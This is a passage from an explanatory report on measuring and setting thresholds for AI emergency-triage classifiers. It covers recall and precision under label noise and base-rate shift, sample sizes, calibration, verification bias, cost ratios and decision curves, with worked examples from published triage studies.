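Small labelling errors can badly distort measured recall when emergencies are rare. Suppose reviewers in the example service correctly identify all 200 emergencies but also mislabel 1% of the 9,800 other contacts as emergencies, adding 98 false labels. At point B the classifier flags 160 of the real emergencies and about 5 of the mislabelled contacts, so measured recall is 165 out of 298, or 55%, when true recall is 80%. The drop would be smaller in practice, since the contacts that reviewers mislabel tend to be borderline, and the classifier also flags borderline contacts more often. It still helps to have two or more clinicians label each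 contact independently, and to report recall with and without the disputed cases.

### When a near miss counts as a catch

When a triage scale has more than two levels, someone also has to decide how far below the correct level a patient can be placed before it counts as a miss. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 synthetic fever cases built from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. For each case, a language model had to choose between referral to hospital within the hour, referral the same day, and treatment at the centre. One of the researchers set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, without a panel of physicians. Immediate referral was correct in 100 cases, which included meningitis, severe malaria and sepsis. The safety score was the share of these 100 patients whom the model did not keep at the centre, so a same-day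 referral did not count as a miss.

All six models scored 100%, including two that almost never answered in the required format. One of those two got only two of 200 cases right and the other only one. They still scored 100% because an unreadable answer does not count as a decision to treat the patient at the centre.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) then scored three models on the same cases more strictly, counting an emergency as caught only if the model referred the patient immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 100% to 23% because it had given 77 of the 100 patients a same-day referral. A delay of several hours can be fatal in bacterial meningitis.

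Strict recall can mislead too when used on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent 51 of the 60 same-day patients to hospital immediately, and a rule that sent every patient there immediately would score 100% on both measures.

How strictly to count missed emergencies depends on what happens to the patient next. Heerschap and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with a structured prompt as a triage tool. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 1, the tool chose a less urgent level for 67%, but went as low as level 3 for only 2%. Its recall is therefore 33% if only level 1 counts and 98% if level 2 counts as well. The lenient figure is defensible for many conditions inside an emergency department, where staff should see level 2 patients quickly and can reassess them. It is much harder to defend at a rural clinic, where a level 2 rating may mean that the patient doesn't set off for hospital until the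 afternoon.

### Correcting precision for the base rate

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of emergencies than a real service sees. Half of the IyàwóBench cases are emergencies, and so are half of the 527 clear-cut cases on which Linzmayer and colleagues measured accuracy. This is a sensible way to get enough emergencies to measure recall, but it makes the precision in the test useless as a forecast. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would do the following for every 1,000 cases:

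| Base rate | Emergencies | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 7% | 70 | 56 | 93 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

The middle row is plausible for telehealth. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage assistant on a Russian telehealth platform. Its emergency detector had a precision of 72%, a recall of 49% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%, which together imply that at most about 9.5% of the test dialogues were emergencies.

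The precision column comes from the formula given earlier, *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)), with the base rate of the service in place of π. Sometimes a vendor publishes only the precision and the make-up of the test set. The same correction then works with odds:

precision odds in use = precision odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test).

If a model has 89% precision on a test set that is half emergencies, its precision odds are about 8 to 1 and the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. At a base rate of 7%, the base-rate odds fall to 7 to 93. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the precision odds become 56 to 93, which is a precision of 38%.

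Both versions assume label shift, meaning that only the base rate differs between the test and the service. Test sets often break this assumption because of how researchers assemble them. Linzmayer and colleagues, for instance, measured accuracy only on clear-cut cases, which is reasonable because the others have no single right answer. But real callers include the ambiguous cases, and a classifier will probably miss more emergencies and raise more false alarms on them, which changing π can't correct.

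The error can be large. Among admitted patients in Boston, nurses put 55% of those who neither died nor needed intensive care at level 1 or 2. Among all adult visits in the Californian study, the nurses' false-positive rate for the same two levels was 16.6%. The two studies define a critical case differently, but much of the gap must come from the kind of patient who counts as a non-emergency. In Boston these were people ill enough to be in hospital, whereas in California they included people with sprained ankles. Anyone who used 55% in the formula for a general emergency department would predict more than three times as many false alarms as the Californian nurses produced. The safest test set is a consecutive run or a random sample of the service's own cases.

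### Counting emergencies, not cases

Only emergencies provide information about recall. If 1% of the 5,000 contacts in a test are emergencies, the recall figure is based on just 50 people.

A standard approximation gives the number of emergencies needed to measure a recall of *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*².

For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 emergencies. To find that many, a service with a base rate of 7% would have to label roughly 2,000 consecutive contacts. The example service, at 2%, would need about 6,900, and an app where 0.2% of users have an emergency would need about 69,000. Measuring the false-positive rate takes far fewer labels. The 2,000 contacts at a 7% base rate include about 1,860 non-emergencies, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 10% to within 1.4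 points.

Comparing the recall of two systems takes more emergencies than measuring the recall of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 90% and 85%, a study that tests the systems on separate groups of patients needs about 680 emergencies in each group. Testing both on the same patients usually takes fewer. Many claims that a new version catches more emergencies come from tests too small to support them.

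A test with no misses in 60 emergencies is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%, because a classifier with that miss rate has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all 60. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of emergencies gives the approximate upper limit, so 100 emergencies without a miss are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Gabriel and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method and give a range of 96.4% to 100% for their perfect safety scores. At the bottom of that range, a 3.6% miss rate, a service with 200 emergencies a month would miss about seven people a month.

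Published tests often include few emergencies. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 135 points at which a patient needed advice, only 26 of which called for urgent care. Two of the models each identified 22 of the 26, a recall of 85%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 94%.

Asking a model about the same patient repeatedly doesn't make up for having few patients. Heerschap and colleagues ran four pulmonary embolism cases 20 times each, and they point out that the 80 outputs still represent only four patients. The repeats show how consistent the tool is on those cases but very little about how it would perform on others. The widely reported figure for how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies has the same weakness because it is based on four emergency vignettes.

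A service that also wants to know its recall for children, or for people over 80, needs about 138 emergencies in that group for the same margin. Few services will have that many at the start, but they can still report the estimates from smaller samples with their ranges, which at least shows where they don't yet know how safe the system is.

### Choosing the threshold on one data set and testing it on another

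Suppose a team tries a hundred thresholds on its test data and keeps the one with the best recall at an acceptable false-positive rate. Some of that performance will be luck, because the threshold was chosen partly for how well it fits chance features of those cases. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one set of cases, fixing it, and then measuring its performance once on cases not used to choose it.

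In one test, a study by You and colleagues tried to detect when a patient had given too little information for safe advice. They used Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible decision, and chose thresholds on 609 development points to catch as many of these cases as possible while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 10%. On new cases, two versions of the detector had false-positive rates of 16% (16 of 98) and 15% (15 of 98). With only 98 negatives, part of the overshoot may be chance, but a service that had planned its staffing around a 10% rate would have had at least 50% more false alarms than expected.

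A model, like a threshold, looks better when it is tested on the same data used to set it. Heerschap and colleagues also built a statistical triage tool, which matched the nurse's exact level in 42.8% of the patients on whom they had fitted it, and in 39.6% when they held back a fifth of the patients for testing.

Development and test data have to be separated by patient. If one person's first call is in the development data and their second is in the test data, the test partly measures what the system memorized about that person. Splitting by date is better still for a service that will use the system on future patients, and data from a different hospital provides a harder test. If a team misses its target on the test data and then adjusts the threshold, that data has become development data, and the team needs a fresh test set to measure the new threshold's performance.

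Aiming slightly below the limit is a precaution that lowers recall only a little. For example, a team that can tolerate a 10% false-positive rate might choose the threshold that gives 8% on the development data.

### Why a threshold of 0.1 need not mean a 10% risk

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.1 can be read as a one-in-ten chance of an emergency only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients who score 0.1 turn out to be emergencies, and likewise for every other score.

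Developers often train on data with a higher share of emergencies than the service will see, which makes the model's scores too high. Flores and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies the odds of the score by the base-rate odds in use and divides by the base-rate odds in training. Suppose half the training cases were emergencies, but only 7% of the service's patients are. A score of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, then corresponds to a risk of 0.8%. To flag patients with a true risk of 10% or more, the service would have to set the threshold at about 0.6. The correction assumes that the model was well calibrated on its training data and that only the base rate has changed.

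Other models were poorly calibrated from the start. You and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap ranged from 13 to 32 percentage points across the five models. They also scored a dummy forecast that ignored the patient and always gave the average frequency of each decision, and its gap was under one point. Calibration therefore shows whether the probabilities can be taken at face value, but not whether the model can tell patients apart.

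A service does not need good calibration everywhere. Someone with a risk of 60% gets flagged at a threshold of 10% even if the model calls it 90%. What matters is whether patients land on the right side of the threshold, and Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives two simple checks for this:

- Among the flagged patients, the share of real emergencies should be above the threshold. If the model overestimates risk, low-risk patients dilute this group and the share can fall below it.
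- Among the unflagged patients, the share should be below the threshold. If the model underestimates risk, emergencies pile up here.

At its chosen risk level, the service would do better to flag nobody if the flagged group fails, and to flag everybody if the unflagged group fails.

At point B, 25% of flagged contacts and 0.4% of unflagged ones are emergencies, so any threshold between those rates, including 10%, passes both checks. These checks are therefore only a minimum. A more precise check uses only patients who scored close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a team could take everyone who scored between 0.08 and 0.12 and see whether about 10% were emergencies. By the sample-size formula, measuring that 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 patients in the band. If the base rate may vary, Flores and colleagues recommend checking calibration across the whole range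 of scores where the threshold might end up.

How much miscalibration matters depends on how the service sets its threshold. If it picks a point from a measured curve of recall and false alarms, the score is only a label, and 0.1 could as well be called "setting 4". If it starts from a judgement about harm, such as "refer anyone with at least a 10% risk", a miscalibrated score will make it refer patients at a different level of risk from the one it chose.

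### Missed emergencies that nobody looks for

Checking a case takes a clinician's time, so services tend to check only the cases that the classifier flagged, since these are few and somebody is already looking at the patients. They can then measure precision correctly but can't calculate recall, because every missed emergency is among the unflagged cases. *Verification bias* is the distortion that occurs when the checked cases don't represent all cases.

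A service can overestimate recall if it checks only a few unflagged cases and pools them with the flagged ones, which can be worse than reporting recall as unknown. Suppose the example service runs at point B and reviews all 650 flagged contacts and a random tenth of the 9,350 unflagged ones. It finds 160 emergencies in the flagged group and, on average, 4 of the 40 that the classifier missed. Pooling these gives a recall of 160 out of 164, or 98%. But each missed emergency in the sample represents ten among all the unflagged contacts, so the correct estimate is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

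*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to validate algorithms that search medical records. Reviewers check every flagged patient and a simple random sample of the rest, then weight each sampled patient by the inverse of the sampling fraction. In the paper's simulations, this method was much less biased than an analysis that treated the checked patients as the whole group.

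Their formulas also show how many reviews a precise estimate needs. For the example service, 935 extra reviews give an estimated recall of 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 61% to 91%. The range is wide because the estimate of missed emergencies depends on finding about four of them. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 4,600 reviews, or half of all the unflagged contacts. Tang and colleagues suggest a second stage that needs fewer reviews when a pilot sample shows that the misses cluster in certain risk groups. Reviewers then sample those groups more heavily, often the patients who scored just below the threshold, and adjust the weights to match. In the simulations, this narrowed the range when misses were concentrated in some groups, but helped little when the scores did not indicate where the misses were.

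Random sampling matters because the alternatives pick patients for reasons connected with how ill they were. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that statistical methods can correct the bias if a patient's chance of being checked depends only on recorded facts, such as the score, age and symptoms. If it depends on the patient's true condition, the correction needs assumptions that the data can't confirm.

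A service that learns of its misses through complaints and return visits hears about the patient who came back the next day with a burst appendix, but it may never hear about the one who went to a different hospital or died at home. Linking the unflagged contacts to regional hospital records and death registrations finds many more of these people, though it brings back the problems of outcome labels. The Boston data have a related gap because the cohort includes only patients whom the hospital admitted, so no analysis of those 10,000 records can count the people whom staff wrongly sent home.

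Reviewers should also not know which contacts the classifier flagged. A clinician who sees a flag tends to read an unclear story as more serious, which raises both measured recall and measured precision. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases in one review pile and hiding the scores keeps the labels independent of the classifier. Repeating the same random sampling every month after launch is also one of the few ways to notice a drop in recall.

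## Turning the cost of each error into a threshold

The threshold depends on one judgement about harm, which is how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. Once someone has settled on this number, called the cost ratio, simple arithmetic gives the threshold.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having an emergency. Let *M* be the harm of missing an emergency and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If the service does not flag the patient, harm follows only if there is an emergency, so the expected harm is *p* × *M*. If it does flag them, harm follows only if there is no emergency, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is the better choice when

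(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is therefore the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. The denominator is 11 because flagging eleven patients at this risk produces, on average, ten false alarms and one caught emergency. A cost ratio of *R* gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + *R*), and a threshold of *t* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *t*) / *t*. A threshold of 5% implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad.

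*M* should include only the harm that catching the emergency would have prevented, because some patients do badly even when a service catches their emergency. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through this for the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer doctors detect and treat, so detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms about 5% of women who have it. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, and the cost ratio is 80 / 5, or 16.

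### Choosing between points A, B and C

The example telehealth service has 200 emergencies among its 10,000 contacts. To compare its operating points, multiply the missed emergencies by the cost ratio and add the false alarms. The result is the total harm, measured in false alarms, and the lowest total in each row is in bold:

| Cost ratio | Flag nobody | Point C | Point B | Point A | Flag everyone |
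|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | **598** | 690 | 2,010 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,098 | **890** | 2,060 | 9,800 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 3,098 | **1,690** | 2,260 | 9,800 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,098 | 4,490 | **2,960** | 9,800 |

Loosening the threshold from C to B adds about 6.5 false alarms for each extra emergency caught, and loosening it from B to A adds 49. Flagging nobody is therefore best below a ratio of about 1, point C is best from there to about 6.5, B from 6.5 to 49, A from 49 to 784, and flagging everyone is best above 784.

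The formula gives the same answer. Moving from B to A flags another 1,500 people, of whom 30, or 2%, have an emergency. A cost ratio of 49 gives a threshold of 1 / 50, which is also 2%. The threshold should be compared with the risk among the extra people A flags. Among all contacts flagged at A, 9% are emergencies, but that average includes the obvious emergencies that B also catches. With a threshold of 5%, B is therefore the better choice, even though A's average is above 5%.

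If a service's scores are calibrated, it can therefore put its cost ratio into the formula to set the threshold. Otherwise, it can count the errors at each threshold on its own test data, weight them by the cost ratio, and choose the threshold with the lowest total harm. For the ovarian model, a cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10% by the formula, but Van Calster and colleagues found the lowest total harm on their test data at 6%. One would expect a gap in this direction from a model that underestimates risk.

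### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same calculation as net benefit, which counts in emergencies caught instead of false alarms. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The weight *t* / (1 − *t*) is one divided by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 10, point B has a net benefit of 160 / 10,000 − (490 / 10,000) × 1/10, which is 0.016 − 0.0049, or 0.0111. At point B, the service therefore does as much good as one that catches 111 emergencies per 10,000 contacts with no false alarms. The highest possible net benefit is the base rate, here 0.02.

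At the same ratio, C has a net benefit of 0.0090 and A has −0.0006. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so at this ratio the service would do slightly better with no classifier than with one running at A. A also fails Hoessly's check that precision should be above the threshold, since its precision is 8.8% and the threshold is 9.1%.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, usually over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. It also has two lines for comparison. The line for flagging nobody is flat at zero, and the line for flagging everyone starts at the base rate and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate. The best option is the one whose line is highest at the threshold that matches the service's cost ratio. If that isn't the model's line, the service is better off flagging everyone or nobody. When two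 models are compared at the same threshold, a difference of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to catching one more emergency per 100 people with no more false alarms.

Net benefits at different thresholds are not comparable, because the weight on false alarms changes with the threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that adding up net benefit across thresholds is valid only under specific assumptions. They also suggest plotting the highest net benefit the model could reach with perfect recalibration. A large gap between that curve and the model's actual curve suggests recalibrating the scores before replacing the model.

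Net benefit also does not show the workload. Hoessly points out that two models can have equal net benefit but different numbers of true positives and false positives, and recommends plotting precision against the threshold beside the decision curve.

### A triage example from Korea

*Beyond Vital Signs* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a model to find patients whom Korean triage nurses had rated too low. The study covered 10,792 adults whom nurses at two hospitals placed in the two least urgent of five levels during 2025. Staff later moved 941 of them, or 8.7%, to a more urgent level. The model uses what the nurse records on arrival, such as pain, vital signs and the time since symptoms began, to predict which patients will be moved. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.72, which is modest, but these patients are hard to tell apart because nurses had already placed the obviously ill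 ones in more urgent levels.

The study reports the share of patients flagged and the share of upgrades caught at three thresholds, from which one can calculate net benefit for the 2,165 test patients:

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Flagged | Upgrades caught | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 85.5% | 94.2% | 0.0583 | 0.0591 |
| 5% | 19 | 53.3% | 79.4% | 0.0449 | 0.0393 |
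| 10% | 9 | 25.4% | 57.1% | 0.0272 | −0.0141 |

At 5%, the threshold that Cha and colleagues prefer, the model's net benefit is 0.0056 higher than that of flagging everyone. This is equivalent to catching about six more upgrades per 1,000 patients, or to doing about 107 fewer unnecessary reviews. At 10%, flagging nobody is the better alternative, and the model's advantage over it is larger.

At 3%, however, flagging everyone is marginally better than using the model, although the paper describes the model as better from 3% to 20%. Staff later upgraded 11 of the 314 test patients the model left unflagged at 3%. That 3.5% rate is above the threshold, so a service with this cost ratio should have reviewed all 314. Eleven patients are too few to establish which approach is better at 3%, but the result doesn't support using the model there.

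Whether 19 is the right ratio depends on what happens after a flag and how much an upgrade benefits the patient. Here, a flag means that a clinician looks at the patient again, which is a much smaller burden than a trip to hospital. Nineteen extra reviews are clearly worthwhile to catch one heart attack, but 94% of the upgrades were only to the middle level, where the ratio is more debatable.

### The cost ratios behind common rules

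Many developers choose a threshold without discussing costs, but any rule they use implies a cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms accepted to catch the last emergency. The table applies common rules to the example service and then to an emergency department with the same curve and a base rate of 10%. It assumes that the curve is straight between B and A.

| Rule | Operating point at a 2% base rate | Implied cost ratio at 2% | Implied cost ratio at 10% |
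|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score above 0.5 | Stricter than C | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F1 | C | about 3 | about 2 |
| Highest Youden's index | A and B tie | 49 | 9 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 90% recall, 15% false-positive rate | 49 | 9 |
| False-positive rate of at most 5% | B | 6.5 to 49 | 1.2 to 9 |
| Miss rate below 10%, with 95% confidence | 94% recall, 19% false-positive rate | 49 | 9 |
| Stated cost ratio of 10 | B | 10 | 10 |

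Much software defaults to a threshold of 50%. Using that threshold with calibrated scores means counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes about emergencies. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, the threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors was 6%. The ovarian model caught 98% of cancers at that threshold and only 76% at 50%.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals twice the true positives divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of emergencies. Flagging one more patient with risk *p* adds 2*p* to the top of this fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if *p* is more than half its current value. F1 is 0.50 at C, which implies a threshold of 25% and a cost ratio of 3. A better classifier reaches a higher F1, so maximising F1 then allows fewer false alarms per emergency, even though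 the harm to patients from each error is the same. Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures on whether the true probabilities give the best expected score and whether the measure keeps statistical performance separate from the cost of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both tests.

*Youden's index* is recall plus specificity minus 1, and is 0.75 at both A and B. It gives recall and specificity equal weight, which implies a threshold equal to the base rate. Each emergency then counts as much as 49 non-emergencies on this telehealth service, 9 in the emergency department and 499 on an advice line where two contacts in a thousand are emergencies, because those are the ratios of non-emergencies to emergencies in each setting.

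*A minimum recall* is easy to explain to a board or a regulator, and anyone can check it without calibrated probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues object that it has no basis in decision theory, because the number of false alarms needed to reach 90% recall depends on the classifier and the base rate. The Korean model had to flag 85.5% of patients to reach 94% recall. It is reasonable to promise a minimum recall only after looking at the curve.

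*A cap on false positives* usually comes from the number of alerts that staff can handle. It only loosely constrains the cost ratio, since a 5% cap leads to point B whether a manager's ratio is 7 or 45.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. The limit applies to future patients with a stated confidence, so the threshold has to leave a margin for chance. Suppose a service wants to be 95% sure that it misses fewer than 10% of emergencies, and it has 200 past emergencies on which to choose the threshold. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer misses among the 200 would be about 3%, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be nearly 6%. The service can therefore allow at most 12 misses, a measured recall of 94%. In the example, this catches eight more emergencies than a plain 90% rule and raises 392 more false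 alarms. With fewer than 29 past emergencies, the service can get this guarantee only by flagging everyone.

### Costs built into a standard and a training objective

The American Heart Association's standard for public defibrillators sets a separate limit for each kind of error. These devices analyse a collapsed person's heart rhythm to determine whether it needs a shock. They should recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation and 75% of cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia, two rhythms that a shock can correct. They should also withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and 95% of other rhythms that do not need one.

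Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, trained a classifier to meet these limits during chest compressions, which distort the signal. They discarded every threshold that broke the sensitivity limits on their validation data, then chose the remaining threshold with the highest specificity, which was 0.70. This resembles Neyman-Pearson classification but lacks its guarantee. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.70 would mean that an unnecessary shock counts as 2.3 times as bad as a missed one, whereas triage usually treats a miss as the worse error. A likely reason is that the device checks the rhythm again after about two minutes, so a miss often means a delay, while shocking a normal heartbeat can cause a dangerous rhythm.

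On new patients, the classifier met both specificity limits that the study had enough cases to judge, but it did not meet both when compressions distorted the signal more strongly. Its measured sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation was 96% to 98%, but this was based on 41 patients, and the standard requires 200.

Triage services could likewise set separate limits, for example a higher minimum recall for heart attack and stroke than for conditions that can wait a few hours. They would then need enough test cases of each condition.

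AI developers also build cost ratios into the objectives they optimise, sometimes without calculating them. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite triage programs repeatedly and kept those with the best score on 45 written cases. The score was 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × emergency recall. They added the recall term because a missed emergency is riskier than an unnecessary referral.

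The 45 cases were 15 emergencies, 15 non-emergencies that needed a clinician and 15 suitable for self-care. Catching one more emergency raises accuracy by 1/45 and emergency recall by 1/15. With weights of 0.85 on accuracy and 0.15 on recall, the score rises by 0.85/45 + 0.15/15, or 0.0289. One false alarm lowers accuracy by 1/45, so the score falls by 0.85/45, or 0.0189. The implied cost ratio is 0.0289 / 0.0189, or about 1.5. Emergency recall would need a weight of 0.75 to reach a ratio of 10 on the same cases. The original weights would imply a ratio of almost 10 on data where 2% of cases are emergencies, so the ratio depends on the case mix as well as the weights.

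The best program raised emergency recall from 60% to 97% and accuracy from 77% to 87%. On average, it caught between five and six more emergencies and made only about one more error on the other cases, which is an improvement under any sensible weighting of the two kinds of error. The weighting matters more once a program is good and can only gain recall by raising more false alarms. On a separate set of 48 cases, the same program caught every emergency, but its accuracy was only 75% because it over-triaged many non-emergencies.

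### An exchange rate from published studies

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases for 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is 3.2 to 3.8 false alarms per extra case caught, if the low ends of the two ranges go together and the high ends do too. The review does not say how the ends pair up, and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 (45 / 38) to 10 (120 / 12). A hospital with a cost ratio of 10 would therefore break even in the worst pairing and gain in the others, but one with a ratio of 3 could lose.

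To calculate these figures, Ashour and colleagues took recall and specificity from studies that reported them at a defined threshold and multiplied them by the base rate. Where a study gave no base rate, they assumed that 5% to 10% of visits were critical. The calculation keeps recall and specificity fixed when the AI moves to a new hospital. It also treats workload as rising in proportion to false alarms, so the last false alarm on a crowded night adds as much work as the first on a quiet one.

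The studies behind the review are also weak. Of the 14 prediction-model studies it assessed, six had a high risk of bias, seven an unclear risk and one a low risk. The projection, which the review calls exploratory, is useful as a first guess at the size of the trade-off, but a hospital should replace it with its own curve as soon as it has one.

### Who should set the ratio

The developer often sets the ratio by default, through the choice of F1 or a threshold of 0.5, although it knows least about the place where the tool will run. Wynants and colleagues treat building a model, validating it and choosing its threshold as separate tasks, and recommend leaving the last until after validation. The organisation that runs the service is the natural one to make the choice, because it knows its base rate, its staffing and how far its patients live from a hospital. It also has to answer for the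 result. (Someone who builds triage on a chatbot can write a cost ratio into its prompt.)

A triage service should not ask only its doctors how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. A doctor may face a complaint or lawsuit over a miss, but rarely hears about the patient who lost a night's sleep and a day's pay to a false alarm. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. Health economists would add the costs to society, such as time off work.

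People find it hard to state a cost ratio but easier to say how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to catch one more heart attack. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for a sensible upper and lower limit on that number instead of a single value. For the ovarian model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. It helps to translate the answers into the service's own numbers. Someone who says 60 should see that this means sending 1,500 more people to hospital each month, of whom 30 have an emergency, and then say whether they stand by their answer.

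### Full departments, different patients and changing answers

The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is wrong when a department is full. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about long waiting lists, where unnecessary referrals delay treatment for people who need it. A service can use more than one ratio to account for this. If a false alarm is three times as harmful on a crowded evening, a ratio of 60 on a quiet day becomes 20, and the best operating point moves from A to B. Patients with identical symptoms would then get different advice on different days, which some services will not accept. Those services can choose a single threshold and judge each possible loosening by whether they could handle all the extra false alarms in their busiest week. This method doesn't assume that every false alarm is equally harmful.

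The same error also affects patients differently. A missed heart attack is more dangerous for someone who lives alone two hours from a hospital, and an unnecessary visit is more expensive for someone without insurance. Wynants and colleagues prefer to give patients a calibrated risk and let them apply their own threshold when there is time to talk. They accept that emergency medicine rarely allows this, and that a few risk groups, each with a recommended action, work better there. Someone using an app at home often has a few minutes, so the app could recommend an action and also show the estimated risk. The service still needs a default for people who are too confused or unwell to use that estimate.

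The most serious objection is that stated ratios are unstable. The clinicians' range for the ovarian model is wide, and official thresholds change too. In 2013, two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment to prevent heart disease, and a US government-backed panel later set a higher threshold. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold has no connection to real harms.

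The usual approach is to test a range of ratios and see whether the decision changes. In the example, everyone whose ratio is between 7 and 49 should choose point B, so colleagues whose ratios differ sevenfold can still agree on the threshold. If their ratios ran from 1.5 to 19, as the ovarian clinicians' did, some would choose C and others B. They would then only have to settle whether catching one more emergency is worth about seven false alarms.

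## Why developers choose high precision or high recall

Few developers publish a cost ratio, but their thresholds imply widely different ones. CLARITY, the triage assistant on a Russian telehealth platform, runs close to point C in the example, where the classifier catches about half of the emergencies and raises few false alarms. Most makers of symptom checkers (apps that ask about symptoms and advise where to seek care) aim nearer to point A. A heart attack is equally dangerous on either service, but different people have to deal with the false alarms, which explains much of the difference.

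### How CLARITY detects emergencies

CLARITY is a chat assistant that asks patients about their symptoms, suggests possible diagnoses and recommends a specialist. Shaposhnikov and colleagues developed it with companies belonging to Sber, a large Russian bank. A fixed script controls the stages of the conversation, and a language model called GigaChat writes the questions and explanations. Patients held 55,856 dialogues with it in about two months.

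A separate emergency detector scores each conversation. It converts the text into three kinds of features:

- how often each word appears in the chat, weighted by how rare the word is in other chats
- which words from a list of critical words appear
- GigaChat's yes-or-no judgement on whether the condition is critical.

The detector compresses these into 423 numbers and passes them to a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. If the score is above 0.11, the system treats the chat as an emergency. In one published example, a patient with high blood pressure answers yes when asked about chest pain or a fast heartbeat, and yes again when asked about vision problems. CLARITY tells them to call 103, the Russian ambulance number, immediately.

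Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained the detector on 2,114 dialogues and tested it on 682 others, which three licensed physicians had each labelled independently. At the threshold of 0.11, precision was 72%, recall was 49% and the false-positive rate was about 2%.

### The developers' reasons

Clinical stakeholders chose the threshold to keep the false-positive rate below 2%. An on-call physician reviews every alert, and some alerts lead to an ambulance. Shaposhnikov and colleagues estimate that about 7% of dialogues are truly critical, and write that higher recall would double the number of alerts and overwhelm the staff who review them. They add that a patient the system misses still has to answer the standard questionnaire about red flags (symptoms that suggest an emergency) shown to every user. They also want few false alarms so that people keep trusting the system. This is reasonable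 because staff who see too many false alerts start to dismiss real ones.

The developers present the setting as provisional. A governance board will review the workload before fixing the operating point, and a planned second stage would filter the alerts produced by a lower threshold.

Their description of the threshold as "conservative" could mislead a buyer, especially as they list it among the system's safety features. In emergency care, a conservative triage rule usually sends people in when in doubt, whereas this threshold saves physicians' time. They also suggest that a more recall-oriented threshold would suit "emergency triage scenarios", although the detector's only job is to find emergencies.

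### What the threshold does to 1,000 patients

If 7% of dialogues are emergencies, 1,000 dialogues include 70 emergencies. The detector catches 34 and misses 36. At a precision of 72%, it also raises 13 false alarms.

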